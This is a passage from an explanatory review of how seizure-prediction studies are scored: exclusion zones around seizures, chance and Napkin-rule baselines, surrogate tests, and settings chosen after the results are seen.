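| 4 hours before, 1 hour after | 08:00 to 13:00 | 6 | 19 | 0.32 |
| 4 hours before and after | 08:00 to 16:00 | 3 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 3 hours before, 5 hours after | 09:00 to 17:00 | 3 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 1 week before and after | The whole day | None | 0 | No rate |

The patient had ten false alarms, but a paper using the four-hour rule would report three. The false-alarm rate falls because the alarms cluster around the seizure, so the excluded hours contain a larger share of the alarms than of the day. If the alarms had been spread evenly over the day, excluding hours would have removed alarms and time in proportion and left the rate about the same.

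### The rules in use

Researchers have applied several versions of the rule to the CHB-MIT recordings. *Epileptic prediction using spatiotemporal information combined with optimal features strategy on EEG* is typical, with 30 minutes of preictal data, interictal data at least four hours from any seizure, and at least three seizures per patient. Wu's team took interictal data only from periods at least five hours after one seizure and at least three hours before the next. Their listed testing times total 187 hours, out of about 512 hours recorded. They tested only two hours for one patient, so the published rate of 0.50 false alarms an hour represents a single false alarm.

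| Source | Recordings | Preictal label | Interictal data begin | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epileptic prediction using spatiotemporal information combined with optimal features strategy on EEG* | CHB-MIT | 30 minutes | 4 hours from any seizure | 14 |
| Koutsouvelis and colleagues | CHB-MIT | 15 to 60 minutes | 4 hours before, 1 hour after | 19 |
| Wu and colleagues | CHB-MIT | 60 minutes | 3 hours before, 5 hours after | 13 |
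| *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* | CHB-MIT | 30 minutes | 1 hour from any seizure | 22 |
| Acharya and colleagues | Intracranial, hospital | 60 minutes | 3 hours from any seizure | 5 |

The Set Transformer paper (2025) gives a practical reason for using a one-hour gap. A model trained with a four-hour gap has never seen EEG from inside it, so its output there is unpredictable and it may raise an alarm up to four hours early. With a one-hour gap, even an alarm at the start of the gap comes no more than an hour before the seizure.

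With the one-hour rule, the Set Transformer system predicted 95.3% of seizures in 13 patients, with 0.129 false alarms an hour. Truong's system, tested on 13 patients with the four-hour rule, predicted 81.2% with 0.16. The Set Transformer system scored well despite the shorter excluded period, but the models differed, so the comparison can't measure that period's effect. The choice of patients also mattered, as the Set Transformer system's sensitivity fell to 80.1% over the 20 patients for whom the method could select electrodes. Even under the one-hour rule, some alarms count as neither correct nor false. An alarm 45 minutes before a seizure, for example, is too early for the 30-minute window but too close to the seizure to count as false.

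A longer zone can also exclude patients with frequent seizures from the study. Winterhalder's team cited a rate of 3.6 seizures a day for monitoring units. If those seizures were evenly spaced, they would come every 6.7 hours, and a zone of four hours on each side would leave no data to score.

The Set Transformer paper lists how much interictal recording came before each of 66 seizures in 15 CHB-MIT patients. Even with only one hour excluded, 29 seizures had essentially none. Patient 3 had 28.4 hours before one seizure and none before the other five. For such a patient, the model compares the half-hours before several seizures with one long stretch from another part of the hospital stay. Anything else that changed over the stay, such as drug levels, could help it distinguish the two.

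### A week away from any seizure

The widest zone comes from a public contest that the American Epilepsy Society and others ran on Kaggle in 2014, with intracranial recordings from five dogs and two people. *Supervised filters for EEG signal in naturally occurring epilepsy forecasting* (Muñoz-Almaraz, Zamora-Martínez and colleagues, 2017), by the team that came third, describes how the organisers chose the data. Contestants received ten-minute clips, and the preictal clips covered the period from 65 to 5 minutes before a seizure. The five-minute gap left time for fast-acting medicine and guarded against seizure activity that an expert might have missed before the marked onset.

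The organisers drew interictal clips at random, but kept them as far from any seizure as they could, to avoid contamination with preictal or postictal EEG. The minimum gap was a week for the dogs but four hours for the humans, because the human recordings lasted up to about a week in total.

The five dogs' recordings total about 28,000 hours, and the training and test clips make up about 1,250 of those hours, or 4.5%. One dog had 29 seizures in 298 days, an average of about one every ten days. Interictal clips from this dog had to come from gaps of more than two weeks between seizures, so no clips came from gaps of average length or shorter.

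A contestant's model therefore had to distinguish the last hour before a seizure from days when no seizure was near. A model could do that by detecting a change that develops over several days, without being able to predict the hour of the seizure. A real device would also have to work on the days in between, which the contest never tested. *Epileptic seizure prediction using successive variational mode decomposition and transformers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 0.18 false alarms an hour on these clips and three further dogs. For the contest dogs, the false alarms were counted only in recordings made far from any seizure.

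The wide gap doesn't guarantee a high score. Andrade, Teixeira and Pinto (2024) tested one simple method on four sets of recordings in *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases*. The AUC was 0.56 on the contest clips, the same as on hospital scalp recordings from the European Epilepsy Database. The clips also have no timestamps, so researchers can't put them back in order and count alarms over a day.

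### The same outputs, in pieces and as alarms

Wang's team scored the same outputs for every patient both by EEG segment (segment-level) and by seizures and alarms (event-level). These four results come from the tests with 24 hours of interictal data, at 900 segments per hour.

| Patient and label | Preictal pieces correct | Interictal pieces correct | Wrong interictal pieces per hour | Seizures predicted | False alarms in 24 hours |
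|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06, 30 minutes | 65.8% | 80.6% | 175 | 7 of 7 | 10 |
| 06, 90 minutes | 68.2% | 92.5% | 68 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| 08, 30 minutes | 58.3% | 91.5% | 77 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 07, 90 minutes | 80.4% | 71.9% | 253 | 4 of 4 | 6 |

In the second row, the network made 68 mistakes an hour, but the system raised no false alarms in a day, presumably because the mistakes were too scattered for 16 out of 20 segments to be wrong together. Patient 08's network had similar segment-level results, yet the system missed half the seizures. In the last row, one false alarm every four hours would put the patient under a false warning for about 40% of an ordinary day, because each warning would last 95 minutes.

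Event-level sensitivity is easy to achieve under Wang's rule because a single run of about 80 seconds, anywhere in a window of up to 90 minutes, counts as predicting a seizure. Andrade's team used a much stricter rule that required a moving average of the output to exceed 0.7. On the European recordings, their model classified 42% of preictal pieces correctly but predicted only 13% of the seizures.

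Their test against chance, which compared the real results with those for randomly moved seizure times, also gave opposite results at the two levels. The real results were better for 50 of 56 patients when scored by pieces, but for only 6 of 46 when scored by alarms. The other ten patients' recordings had no times, so alarms could not be scored. With thousands of pieces per patient, a model barely better than guessing can pass the test scored by pieces and still be useless as an alarm.

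Segment-level scores are useful to developers because they don't depend on the alarm rule and provide thousands of results to compare, even when a patient has only four seizures. They mislead readers who take them as a description of how a device would perform. For example, Koutsouvelis's team reports an interictal score of 95.34%, which at 720 segments an hour amounts to 33.6 false positives every hour. The team expected further processing to remove most of these but didn't test it.

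### Clean examples for training, every hour for the test

The argument for excluding data is strongest in training. Nobody knows whether EEG from two hours before a seizure is preictal, and training on mislabeled examples makes a model worse. Leaving out the doubtful hours shrinks the training set but reduces labeling errors. A researcher might also exclude these hours from the test, because an alarm two hours early could be a correct response to a real change that the test would otherwise count as a false alarm.

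But the warning window already exists to settle that question. A team that believes risk rises three hours before a seizure can set a three-hour window and accept the extra time in warning. Excluding those hours from the test gives the system the benefit of a long window without counting the extra time in warning.

A symmetrical exclusion zone also hides a difference between the hours before and after a seizure. A device can detect a seizure and then stay silent for an hour, so a researcher can fairly exclude that hour from the test if the device would really be silent and any seizure in that hour counts as missed. A device cannot do the same for the four hours before a seizure, because the seizure's timing is not yet known.

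The doubtful hours can even be useful for training. When Wu's team added a postictal class, their network mistook fewer postictal segments for preictal ones in all seven patients they could test. Three of the seven still had high rates of this error for up to three hours, which the team learned only by running the network on hours that their interictal rule had excluded.

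## Chance and simple baselines: what a score has to beat

A long warning window raises a device's score even if the device doesn't use brain signals. Researchers can therefore correct for many generous settings by scoring a no-skill predictor under the same rules and checking how far their system beats it. The strength of this evidence depends on which no-skill predictor they choose.

Snyder and Leyde (2008) describe a random predictor in *Methods and Systems for Characterizing and Generating a Patient-Specific Seizure Advisory System*, a patent application from NeuroVista. Every hour, someone draws one of ten slips numbered 1 to 10 from a hat, then returns it. If the number is 8 or less, they predict a seizure within the hour. This method will predict 80% of seizures, but it will also keep the patient under warning 80% of the time. Counting a 9 as a warning too raises both figures to 90%.

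### Matching the time in warning

Winterhalder's random device raises alarms at the system's false prediction rate, which can look low even when each warning lasts for hours. Snyder, Echauz and colleagues (2008), in *The statistics of a practical seizure warning system*, instead matched their chance predictor to the system's time in warning. DiLorenzo and colleagues explain that NeuroVista wanted this because almost any algorithm could approach 100% sensitivity if seizures were frequent enough and the period in which one could count as predicted was long enough.

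The chance predictor triggers at random, on average λ times an hour. Each trigger turns a warning on for the prediction horizon h plus the warning window w, and a trigger during a warning extends it. A warning is on whenever at least one trigger occurred in the preceding h + w, so the share of time in warning, ρ, is

ρ = 1 − e^(−λ(h + w)).

Researchers measure ρ for the real system and work backwards to the trigger rate:

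λ = −ln(1 − ρ) / (h + w).

The expected sensitivity of the chance predictor is then

S(chance) = 1 − exp[−λ(h + w) + (1 − e^(−λh))].

The term (1 − e^(−λh)) is the probability of a trigger in the last period of length h before the seizure, when a new warning comes too late to count. With no prediction horizon, h is zero, so the term is zero and S(chance) equals ρ, just as the hat's sensitivity equalled its time in warning.

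Ozdemir and Yildirim (2014), in *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers*, used a 5-minute horizon and a 35-minute window on intracranial recordings from 21 Freiburg patients. Warnings were on for 13.896% of the time on average. A chance predictor with the same time in warning would trigger at a rate of λ = −ln(0.86104) / 40 = 0.00374 per minute, or about once every four and a half hours, and have a sensitivity of 12.3%. The system predicted 84 of the 87 seizures, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

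Howbert and colleagues gave their chance predictor the same warning length, extension rule, horizon and total time in warning as their real system, so lengthening the system's warnings also lengthens the chance predictor's. The settings still matter somewhat, since the number of patients whose seizures Gadhoumi and colleagues could predict better than chance depended on how long each warning lasted.

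Any error in the time in warning also makes the correction wrong. Ozdemir and Yildirim's figure seems to come from interictal recordings alone, because 0.205 false alarms an hour at 40 minutes each would fill 13.7% of the time. If their system warned more often in the unscored hours around seizures, the true time in warning was higher and the chance predictor was too weak.

### Four seizures out of five

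A system can beat the expected chance sensitivity by luck, especially when a patient has few seizures. The usual check is a binomial test. Suppose the system predicts n of N seizures, and each seizure independently has probability S of falling inside a chance warning. The probability that luck alone predicts n or more is

p = sum over k from n to N of [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × S^k × (1 − S)^(N − k).

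In an example from Snyder and Leyde, 138 hours of recording are divided into 92 periods of 90 minutes. The algorithm raised an alert in 25 of them, so S is 25/92, or 27.2%. It predicted four of five seizures. The probability of predicting at least four by chance is 5 × 0.272^4 × 0.728 + 0.272^5, or about 2%, which is below the conventional 5% limit. If the algorithm had predicted only three, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would have been 13%, so a single seizure determines whether this patient counts as predictable.

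Whether a score beats chance can also depend on how researchers count warning time. In Chen and colleagues' study, the system predicted all three of dog P2's lead seizures with a reported 27% of time in warning. If we ignore the 30-minute horizon, the probability of predicting all three by chance is 0.27^3, or 2%. If the three-day "high alert" after each lead seizure counts as warning, the share of time in warning rises to about 48% and the probability to 11%. If the researchers had instead divided the reported warning time by the full length of the test, including days without a recording, the share would have fallen to 6% and the probability to 0.02%.

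Comparing a score with chance or a simple baseline doesn't work once patients can act on the warnings. Snyder and Leyde point out that a device whose warnings let a patient prevent every seizure would have a sensitivity of zero. The comparison has to use stored recordings, or patients who cannot see the warnings.

### One lucky warning, four predicted seizures

The binomial test assumes that seizures are independent, which clustered seizures are not. In an invented example, a patient has 12 seizures in three clusters of four. A device that ignores the EEG has warnings on 20% of the time, and each warning lasts long enough to cover a whole cluster. By luck, the warnings cover two of the clusters, so the device predicts eight of the 12 seizures.

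The binomial test gives a probability of 0.06% for eight or more hits out of 12 when each has a 20% chance. But the device only had to succeed by chance in two of three attempts, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2^2 × 0.8 + 0.2^3, or 10%. That is almost 180 times the probability from the binomial test, so the test overstated the evidence.

In real recordings from Howbert's dog 004, warnings were on for 30% of the time, which gives a matched chance sensitivity of about 29%. The system predicted 11 of the 15 seizures, and a result this good would occur by chance about 0.04% of the time. It predicted four of the eight lead seizures, which would occur by chance 17% of the time. The same warnings could therefore give a highly significant result in a paper that scored every seizure and a non-significant result in a paper that scored only lead seizures.

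Clustering also helps predictors that use it deliberately. A rule that misses the first seizure of every cluster and catches the rest would pass the binomial test on Chen's dog L2 with a p-value far below one in a billion. Snyder and Leyde had noticed real algorithms behaving this way and suspected that some were detecting the brain's recovery from the previous seizure. They left clustered seizures out of their own database, which had 230 seizures from 57 people.

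Other researchers keep the binomial test and state its assumption that seizures are independent. *Ngram-Derived Pattern Recognition for the Detection and Prediction of Epileptic Seizures* justifies this assumption by the long interictal periods in its data. That is reasonable if those periods are long compared with the patient's seizure clusters, but readers can check this only if the paper lists the seizure times.

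### What a shuffle preserves

Researchers can avoid the formulas by building the chance predictor from the patient's own data. They randomise part of the record many times, score each randomised version (a "surrogate") and check whether the real system scores higher. With 19 surrogates, a system with no skill has a one in 20 chance of beating them all.

Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction: Any better than chance?*, showed that a predictor with no skill can pass a test meant to rule out chance. They simulated 100,000 patients, each with 15 seizures over about five days. The predictor raised no alarms for seven to ten hours after every seizure, to imitate the effect of recovery on the EEG, and then raised them at random. An alarm was correct if a seizure followed within an hour. When tested against Winterhalder's formula for random prediction, the predictor passed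 in almost 80% of patients, although the threshold was set so that a predictor with no skill should pass in 5%.

The formula assumes a constant alarm rate. In this simulation, the silent hours filled about 83% of the recording, but only about 53% of the seizures fell in them. Alarms were therefore much more frequent just before seizures than on average, for a reason unrelated to foresight. Snyder's predictor also triggers at a constant rate, so it has the same weakness.

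Removing the silent period lowered the figure to 15%, which was still too high because the alarms were more evenly spaced than random ones. Even alarms that met every assumption of the formula passed the test in up to 7.8% of patients when they averaged one every 26 hours, because a few alarms give a poor estimate of the rate.

The shuffles in use differ in what they keep.

| What researchers randomise | What they preserve | Main weakness |
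|---|---|---|
| Seizure times, by shuffling the gaps between seizures | Every alarm, and the lengths of the gaps between seizures | Breaks any link between an alarm and the seizure before it; few seizures allow few different shuffles |
| The EEG measure that triggers the alarms | Seizure times, and chosen properties of the measure, such as its range of values and how slowly it changes | Slow to compute, and may change the number of alarms |
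| Alarm times, by drawing new gaps from the recorded gaps between alarms | Seizure times, and the typical spacing of alarms | Assumes the system behaves the same way at all times |
| Alarm times, drawing the first gap after each seizure separately | Seizure times, the spacing of alarms, and the usual delay between a seizure and the next alarm | Researchers must first notice that the system behaves differently after a seizure |

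Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues introduced the two alarm-time methods. With the last one, the silent predictor beat all 19 surrogates in 4.0% of patients, close to the 5% expected by chance. The same shuffle should also expose a device that turns on a warning after every seizure, because the shuffled alarms would follow each seizure just as promptly. Shuffling the seizure times instead would make the device seem to have skill, because the alarms would stay in place while the seizures moved away from them.

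The shuffle can still detect real predictive ability. When about a quarter of the simulated alarms came from a predictor that had information about when seizures were due, it did so in about 80% of patients. But outperforming the surrogates rules out only the explanations that the researchers built into them.

Researchers also have to compare the system with the whole set of surrogates instead of their average. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues criticise a 2005 study by Chaovalitwongse and colleagues in which eight of ten patients' results beat the surrogate average. A system with no skill would beat that average in about half of patients, so it would do so in eight or more of ten about 5% of the time. The 2005 study gave a full comparison and a p-value only for the patient with the best result.

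### Patients with fewer seizures get better scores

Every patient has a rough idea of how often their seizures come, but none of these chance predictors uses it. In *Necessary for seizure forecasting outcome metrics*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much that knowledge helps with daily forecasts. They used the seizure diaries of 3,994 people on the Seizure Tracker app, records of convulsions from 2,350 users of a detection wristband, and nine simulated diaries of 10,000 days each, with one to nine seizure days a month.

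The study compared two forecasters for each diary. One was a moving average, which forecasts tomorrow's risk from the share of recent days with a seizure. The other was a "permuted truth", a perfect forecast with its days shuffled, which stands in for the permutation tests common in forecasting papers. The moving average matched or beat the shuffled forecast in all 12 comparisons, which covered four measures and three datasets.

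The arithmetic of the Brier score, where lower is better, explains much of this. Suppose a patient has a seizure on a share q of days. A forecaster who gives q every day has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q)^2 + (1 − q)q^2 = q(1 − q).

If a patient has seizures on a share q of days, a shuffled perfect forecast gives 1 on the same share of days and 0 on the rest, regardless of when the seizures come. It is wrong on an expected share 2q(1 − q) of days, and each wrong day has a squared error of 1, so its expected Brier score is 2q(1 − q). A model that has learned only the patient's seizure rate and forecasts q every day scores half as much, and lower is better.

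| Seizure days in a 30-day month | Brier score, giving the patient's own rate every day | Brier score, shuffled perfect forecast | Area under the precision-recall curve with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The last column concerns the precision-recall measure, which reflects how many of the days a model flags turn out to be seizure days. Random forecasts score the seizure rate on this measure. A study that recruits people with rare seizures will therefore report a better Brier score, and one that recruits people with frequent seizures will report a better precision-recall result, even if the forecasts in both are worthless.

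Chang and colleagues found no such dependence for the AUC, which stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6 for both forecasters at every frequency. This holds when researchers calculate the AUC within each patient, but pooling patients brings the dependence back. For example, if one patient has nine seizure days a month, another has one, and each patient's forecast is their own rate every day, the AUC within each patient is 0.5, no better than guessing. Pooled over both patients, it is 0.74, because most of the seizure days belong to the patient with the higher forecast.

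### The Napkin rule

The "Napkin method" is a moving average simple enough to work out on a napkin, hence the name. The probability of at least one seizure tomorrow is estimated as the number of calendar days with at least one seizure in the last 90, divided by 90. Nine seizure days give a forecast of 10%, whether they were consecutive or ten days apart. The patient repeats the calculation each day with the most recent 90 days.

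Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, compared this rule with five models that forecast the next day's risk from diaries. Three were neural networks of increasing complexity. The fourth, a point-process model (PPGLM), estimates a changing seizure rate from the patient's history, and the fifth, Cycle, detects repeating rhythms in past seizures. They trained the networks and the point-process model separately for patients with different seizure frequencies. They tested all five models on 1,101 Seizure Tracker users held back from training, and on 36 patients whom staff had contacted weekly to keep their diaries complete. Those 36 patients kept their diaries prospectively, but the researchers made the forecasts after the studies had ended.

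No model passed "the napkin test", which required beating the rule on the Brier score, the AUC and the precision-recall measure across seizure frequencies. The team also ran the conventional permutation test, and the next table gives the share of patients for whom each forecaster was significantly better than its own shuffled forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier score, 1,101 patients | AUC, 1,101 patients | AUC, 36 prospective patients |
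|---|---|---|---|
| Napkin rule | 86.1% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Perceptron (simplest network) | 94.9% | 50.6% | 11.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 89.1% | 51.7% | 9.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.5% | 52.7% | 13.9% |
| PPGLM | 86.6% | 46.9% | 12.5% |
| Cycle | 24.8% | 26.9% | 13.8% |

The convolutional network beat chance in 90% of patients, and a paper about the network alone could have reported only that result. But the Napkin rule beat chance in 86% of patients, and Chang and colleagues consider that rule too inaccurate for decisions about safety.

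On the 1,101 held-back patients, several models differed significantly from the rule on one or two measures. For example, the multilayer perceptron and the point-process model beat it on the precision-recall measure at low seizure frequencies. These differences were small, and the models still counted as failures because they had to win on all three measures. The significance test also detects only whether a model and the rule differ, so the researchers judged by eye from the plots which did better.

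The results from the 36 prospective patients are weaker evidence than the failure on 1,101 patients. No model differed significantly from the rule on any measure among the 36, but one frequency group contained a single patient and another none, so a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Retraining the models with information on seizure severity, or to forecast only convulsions, did not help either.

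### Stirling's objection

The team's version of the Cycle model may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers averaged its hourly forecasts into daily ones, which they acknowledge might have diluted the rhythms it depends on. Stirling and colleagues, from the group that developed Cycle, replied with AUCs from their own patients. Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026) quote these AUCs in their response, *Deployable seizure forecasting requires clinically meaningful performance*.

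| Seizure record | Patients | Forecast | Cycle | Napkin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 24 | Hourly | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| EEG | 24 | Daily | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Diary | 808 | Hourly | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Diary | 808 | Daily | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Chang and colleagues used the Stirling group's code, so they attribute the disagreement mainly to the patients. They recommend dropping the 101 diary patients and eight EEG patients who averaged more than one seizure every two days, for whom a daily forecast makes little sense. They argue that Cycle's advantage is marginal in discrimination and almost absent in calibration (how well the stated probabilities match what happens). They think Stirling's figures confirm their conclusion. They worry that patients will read "statistically significant" as "accurate" and drive when they should not.

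This is a fair reading for daily forecasts, where an AUC of 0.58 is only slightly better than guessing. The hourly figures are harder to dismiss, since the 2026 study didn't test hourly forecasts. The response also doesn't specify how large an improvement would be clinically meaningful.

But an hourly AUC near 0.5 for the Napkin rule proves little, because the rule gives 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. practically the same probability and so can't rank the hours of a day. A patient who always has seizures around dawn could rank them better. A tougher baseline would count past seizures by hour of the day, but the exchange includes no result for one.

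The published finding therefore covers only forecasts of next-day risk made from diaries, for Seizure Tracker users with between 0.5 and 9.5 seizures a month. It doesn't cover systems that read heart rate, movement or EEG. The 2024 study used wristband data, but only the times of convulsions, which the researchers treated as another diary. The researchers think the same standard should apply to every kind of system, but they had not applied it to EEG or other body signals.

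Most EEG forecasts have been tested only against chance, which is the weaker test. According to Physician's Weekly, a medical news outlet, forecasts by Baud and colleagues from multi-day cycles in brain activity beat chance 24 hours ahead in 15 of 18 patients, and then in 103 of 157 others (66%). Since the Napkin rule can beat a shuffle in 44% or 86% of diary users, depending on the measure, that result leaves open whether the EEG improved on forecasts based on the patients' seizure rates alone. Another reason for caution is that *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) found that cycle-based forecasts performed substantially worse when they could use only past data.

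The Napkin rule would be too easy for an alarm system with a 30-minute window to beat, because the rule's output barely changes within a day. A baseline that used the patient's history at that timescale would have to include the hour of the day and the time since the last seizure, and it would have to spend as much time in warning as the system being tested.

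## Settings chosen after the results are seen

A comparison with a baseline is fair only if the researchers fixed their settings before they saw the scores. If they try several warning windows and publish the best result, their system gets several attempts and the baseline usually gets only one. There is good evidence that researchers search for favourable settings, but almost none about whether they do so to flatter their systems, as some critics claim.

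### What published papers reveal about the choice

Studies of the same recordings use different settings, such as the different seizure-free intervals applied to the same dogs, and few papers explain their choices. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* compares its results with those of three earlier systems tested on the CHB-MIT recordings, and lists the origin of the alarm threshold as "not reported" for all three. One of these systems predicted 84.4% of seizures in patients it had not been trained on, with 0.232 false alarms an hour. A reader can't tell whether its designers used those patients' data to choose the threshold.

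Chen and colleagues argue that designers should fix settings such as warning length in advance on clinical grounds, but they made their own warnings four hours long to match the stretches of EEG they used for training.

Many teams try several values for the prediction horizon and warning window. According to *The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models*, researchers optimize them for high sensitivity and few false alarms. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* combined its three warning windows with preictal labels of 3, 5 and 10 minutes, giving at least nine versions.

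*A personalized and evolutionary algorithm for interpretable EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* shows results for only the best-performing preictal length for each patient and puts the others in a supplement. The researchers had kept this length out of their program's automatic search because a longer period could raise the score without reflecting anything in the brain. Picking the best length after seeing the results reintroduces much of the same effect.

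None of this proves that researchers set out to mislead, although *Bridging the Gap Between Patient-specific and Patient-independent Seizure Prediction via Knowledge Distillation* alleges that some definitions of lead seizures were chosen to do so. A team could have picked 30 minutes to look good or copied it from an earlier paper, and the published number would be the same. Some choices also work against the people who make them. Chen and colleagues adopted a seizure-free interval that made their task harder. Their abstract also gives 0.78 false warnings a day, the figure for a weaker version of their system, when the final version raised 0.71.

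Many settings are chosen for legitimate reasons. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning* took its 30-minute window from earlier CHB-MIT studies and fixed it before testing. Wang and colleagues also took their 5-minute horizon from earlier work. Lopes and colleagues chose 30 minutes because it was within the range favoured in earlier searches and kept the patient's wait short. Horizons can also differ because the responses to a warning differ.

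Researchers also have to compromise when seizures are scarce. Lopes's team required 4.5 hours between lead seizures, probably because they trained on the four hours before each seizure and discarded the half hour after the previous one. A longer interval would have left fewer patients with the three lead seizures the study required.

Even a study that copies a default setting from earlier work may be using one already fitted to its test data. Most studies of scalp EEG test on the same 198 CHB-MIT seizures, and earlier teams may have settled on 30 minutes partly because it worked well on those seizures.

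### Trying ten settings

Suppose that nothing in a patient's EEG predicts seizures. A test at the 5% level will still give a significant result one time in 20. If a researcher tries m independent settings, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m.

For ten settings this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

In practice, results from different settings tend to rise and fall together. With the same alarms, for example, a 60-minute warning window counts every success that a 30-minute window counts. The last column of the table assumes that the test results follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

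| Settings tried | Chance that at least one passes, independent settings | Chance that at least one passes, related settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 18 | 60% | 32% |

Windows of 30 and 35 minutes would be much more closely related than this, and trying both would add little to the 5%.

The effect grows when researchers search for the best setting separately for each patient. Among 20 patients whose seizures can't be predicted, one would be expected to pass a significance test at the 5% level with a fixed setting, but about eight would pass with the best of ten independent settings.

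Searching for the best setting also inflates the size of the result, especially when there are few seizures. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of predicting each seizure at every setting. If a patient has four seizures and the researcher reports the best of three independent settings, the expected sensitivity is 71%. With 40 seizures, it would be about 57%.

Searching through many settings does no harm if the researchers score the winner on new data. The NeuroVista engineers evaluated more than 5,000 ways of measuring the EEG, as DiLorenzo and colleagues describe, but then tested their algorithms on recordings from 49 patients that had been set aside for testing. *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes* limits tuning for each patient to a training set containing the first four seizures, and warns that methods highly optimized on small, selected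 data may do worse on long continuous recordings. Batista and colleagues also tested their choice of warning window for each patient on new data.

### Choosing electrodes by their test scores

Wang and colleagues (2026) show how many choices can accumulate in one study. They tested each of their six combinations of interictal and preictal data with three ways of using the electrodes, which makes 18 versions for each of ten patients:

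1. In Strategy 1, a single network reads all the electrodes.
2. In Strategy 2, a separate network reads each electrode, and the networks vote on each four-second piece of EEG.
3. In Strategy 3, the researchers rank the electrodes by their F1 scores, let the best one vote, then the best two, and so on, and keep the number of electrodes that gives the best result.

They then reported the best-performing strategy for each patient. They describe no separate data for ranking the electrodes or choosing their number, so they seem to have made these choices using the same EEG segments that produced the final scores. One patient had 128 electrodes, which allowed up to 128 versions of Strategy 3. The team also compared the results of three alarm rules before choosing one.

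Strategy 3 outperformed Strategy 2 overall, but this is nearly guaranteed. If the number of voting electrodes can go up to the full set, Strategy 2 is one of the options within Strategy 3, so Strategy 3 can't do worse on the measure used to choose. Strategy 3 did not differ significantly from Strategy 1 on any of the seven measures after correction for multiple tests. Wang's team nevertheless called its advantage stable and practically meaningful, because most of the differences favored it. Picking the best option from the test results would produce this pattern even if choosing electrodes brought no real benefit.

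The best strategy for a single patient also changed with the label length. For patient 14 it was Strategy 1 with a 30-minute label, Strategy 3 with 60 minutes and Strategy 1 with 90. The ranking of electrodes changed too, which the team attributes to changes in brain state over long recordings. Random differences between nearly equal options would produce similar changes.

The significance tests did not account for this search. For patient 07, with 24 hours of interictal data and a 90-minute window, the system predicted all four seizures with 0.25 false alarms an hour. Under the paper's formula, a random predictor has a 31% chance of predicting each seizure and about a 1% chance of predicting all four, although the table lists the result as 0.000. A 1% result is much weaker evidence when it is the best of up to 76 ways of using 75 electrodes.

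Selection can't explain most of the study's success, though. With 24 hours of interictal data, six of the ten patients had an AUC above 0.98 at every preictal length, so the search could barely improve their results. Selection could matter much more for the other four, whose AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.83.

The team published results for all six combinations of preictal length and amount of interictal data, but the abstract gives the lowest false-alarm rate, 0.05 an hour. The comparison with earlier studies includes the three results with 24 hours of interictal data and leaves out the three with 48 hours, which had a higher false-alarm rate at every preictal length. One innocent explanation is that an earlier study by the same group had used 24 hours.

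### Thresholds set to 30% time in warning

Three earlier studies of the dog recordings fixed time in warning at 0.30, then adjusted the alarm threshold on the test data to get the highest sensitivity, about 0.70. Chen and colleagues call this a form of overfitting, because a real device needs a threshold before the data arrive.

A device couldn't use a completed recording to find the threshold that keeps warnings on for 30% of it, but the advantage of doing so is narrower than "overfitting" suggests. Lowering a threshold can only add warnings, so each system has essentially one threshold that meets the 30% target. Researchers can find it without knowing when the seizures happened, so they are not choosing the threshold that catches the most seizures. They do gain perfect control over the warning time. A threshold set on last month's EEG might keep warnings on for 20% of this month, or for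 45%. Errors of that size matter because sensitivity can change substantially with warning time. In Howbert's dog 004, sensitivity on all seizures was 0.47 with warnings on for 20% of the time and 0.73 with 30%.

Chen's team tuned two cut-offs on the training data of one dog, P2, and used the same cut-offs for all four dogs. Leaving out P2's perfect score lowers the pooled sensitivity only from 82% to 80%, so tuning on that dog raised the pooled figure very little.

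Other researchers choose the threshold without using the test data. *CLSP-REQA* (2026) fixes it in advance at 0.5 for every patient, so no information can leak through that choice, but this may give one patient constant alarms and another none. *CG-MambaNet* uses separate validation data to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

### An "oracle" that predicts fewer seizures

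*Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* tested how well a threshold transfers to a new patient. Mason Dana and Khandaker Mamun Ahmed left out one CHB-MIT patient at a time and trained on the rest. They set aside 15% of the development data and tried 300 thresholds on it, aiming for at most one false alarm an hour. They used the same 15% to choose the rule for combining positive pieces and the silent period after an alarm. They then applied everything unchanged to the left-out patient.

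For comparison, they also built an "oracle", whose threshold they chose using the test patient's own seizure labels. It was also limited to at most one false alarm an hour. The next table gives the results for 20 patients, and its last two rows add the sensitivity of a blind device that spaces its alarms evenly.

| | Threshold from other patients | Oracle threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74.2% | 60.9% |
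| False alarms per hour | 1.244 | 0.951 |
| Sensitivity of a blind device at the same alarm rate | 62% | 48% |
| Advantage over the blind device | 12 points | 13 points |

The oracle threshold, which was tuned on the answers, predicted fewer seizures than the ordinary threshold because it stayed within the limit and the ordinary one did not. The ordinary thresholds gave an acceptable number of alarms in the development data but were too low for new patients, so the system raised more true and false alarms. The two versions are about equally good when measured against the blind device. A paper that reported only the 74.2% would make the version that exceeded its own limit look better.

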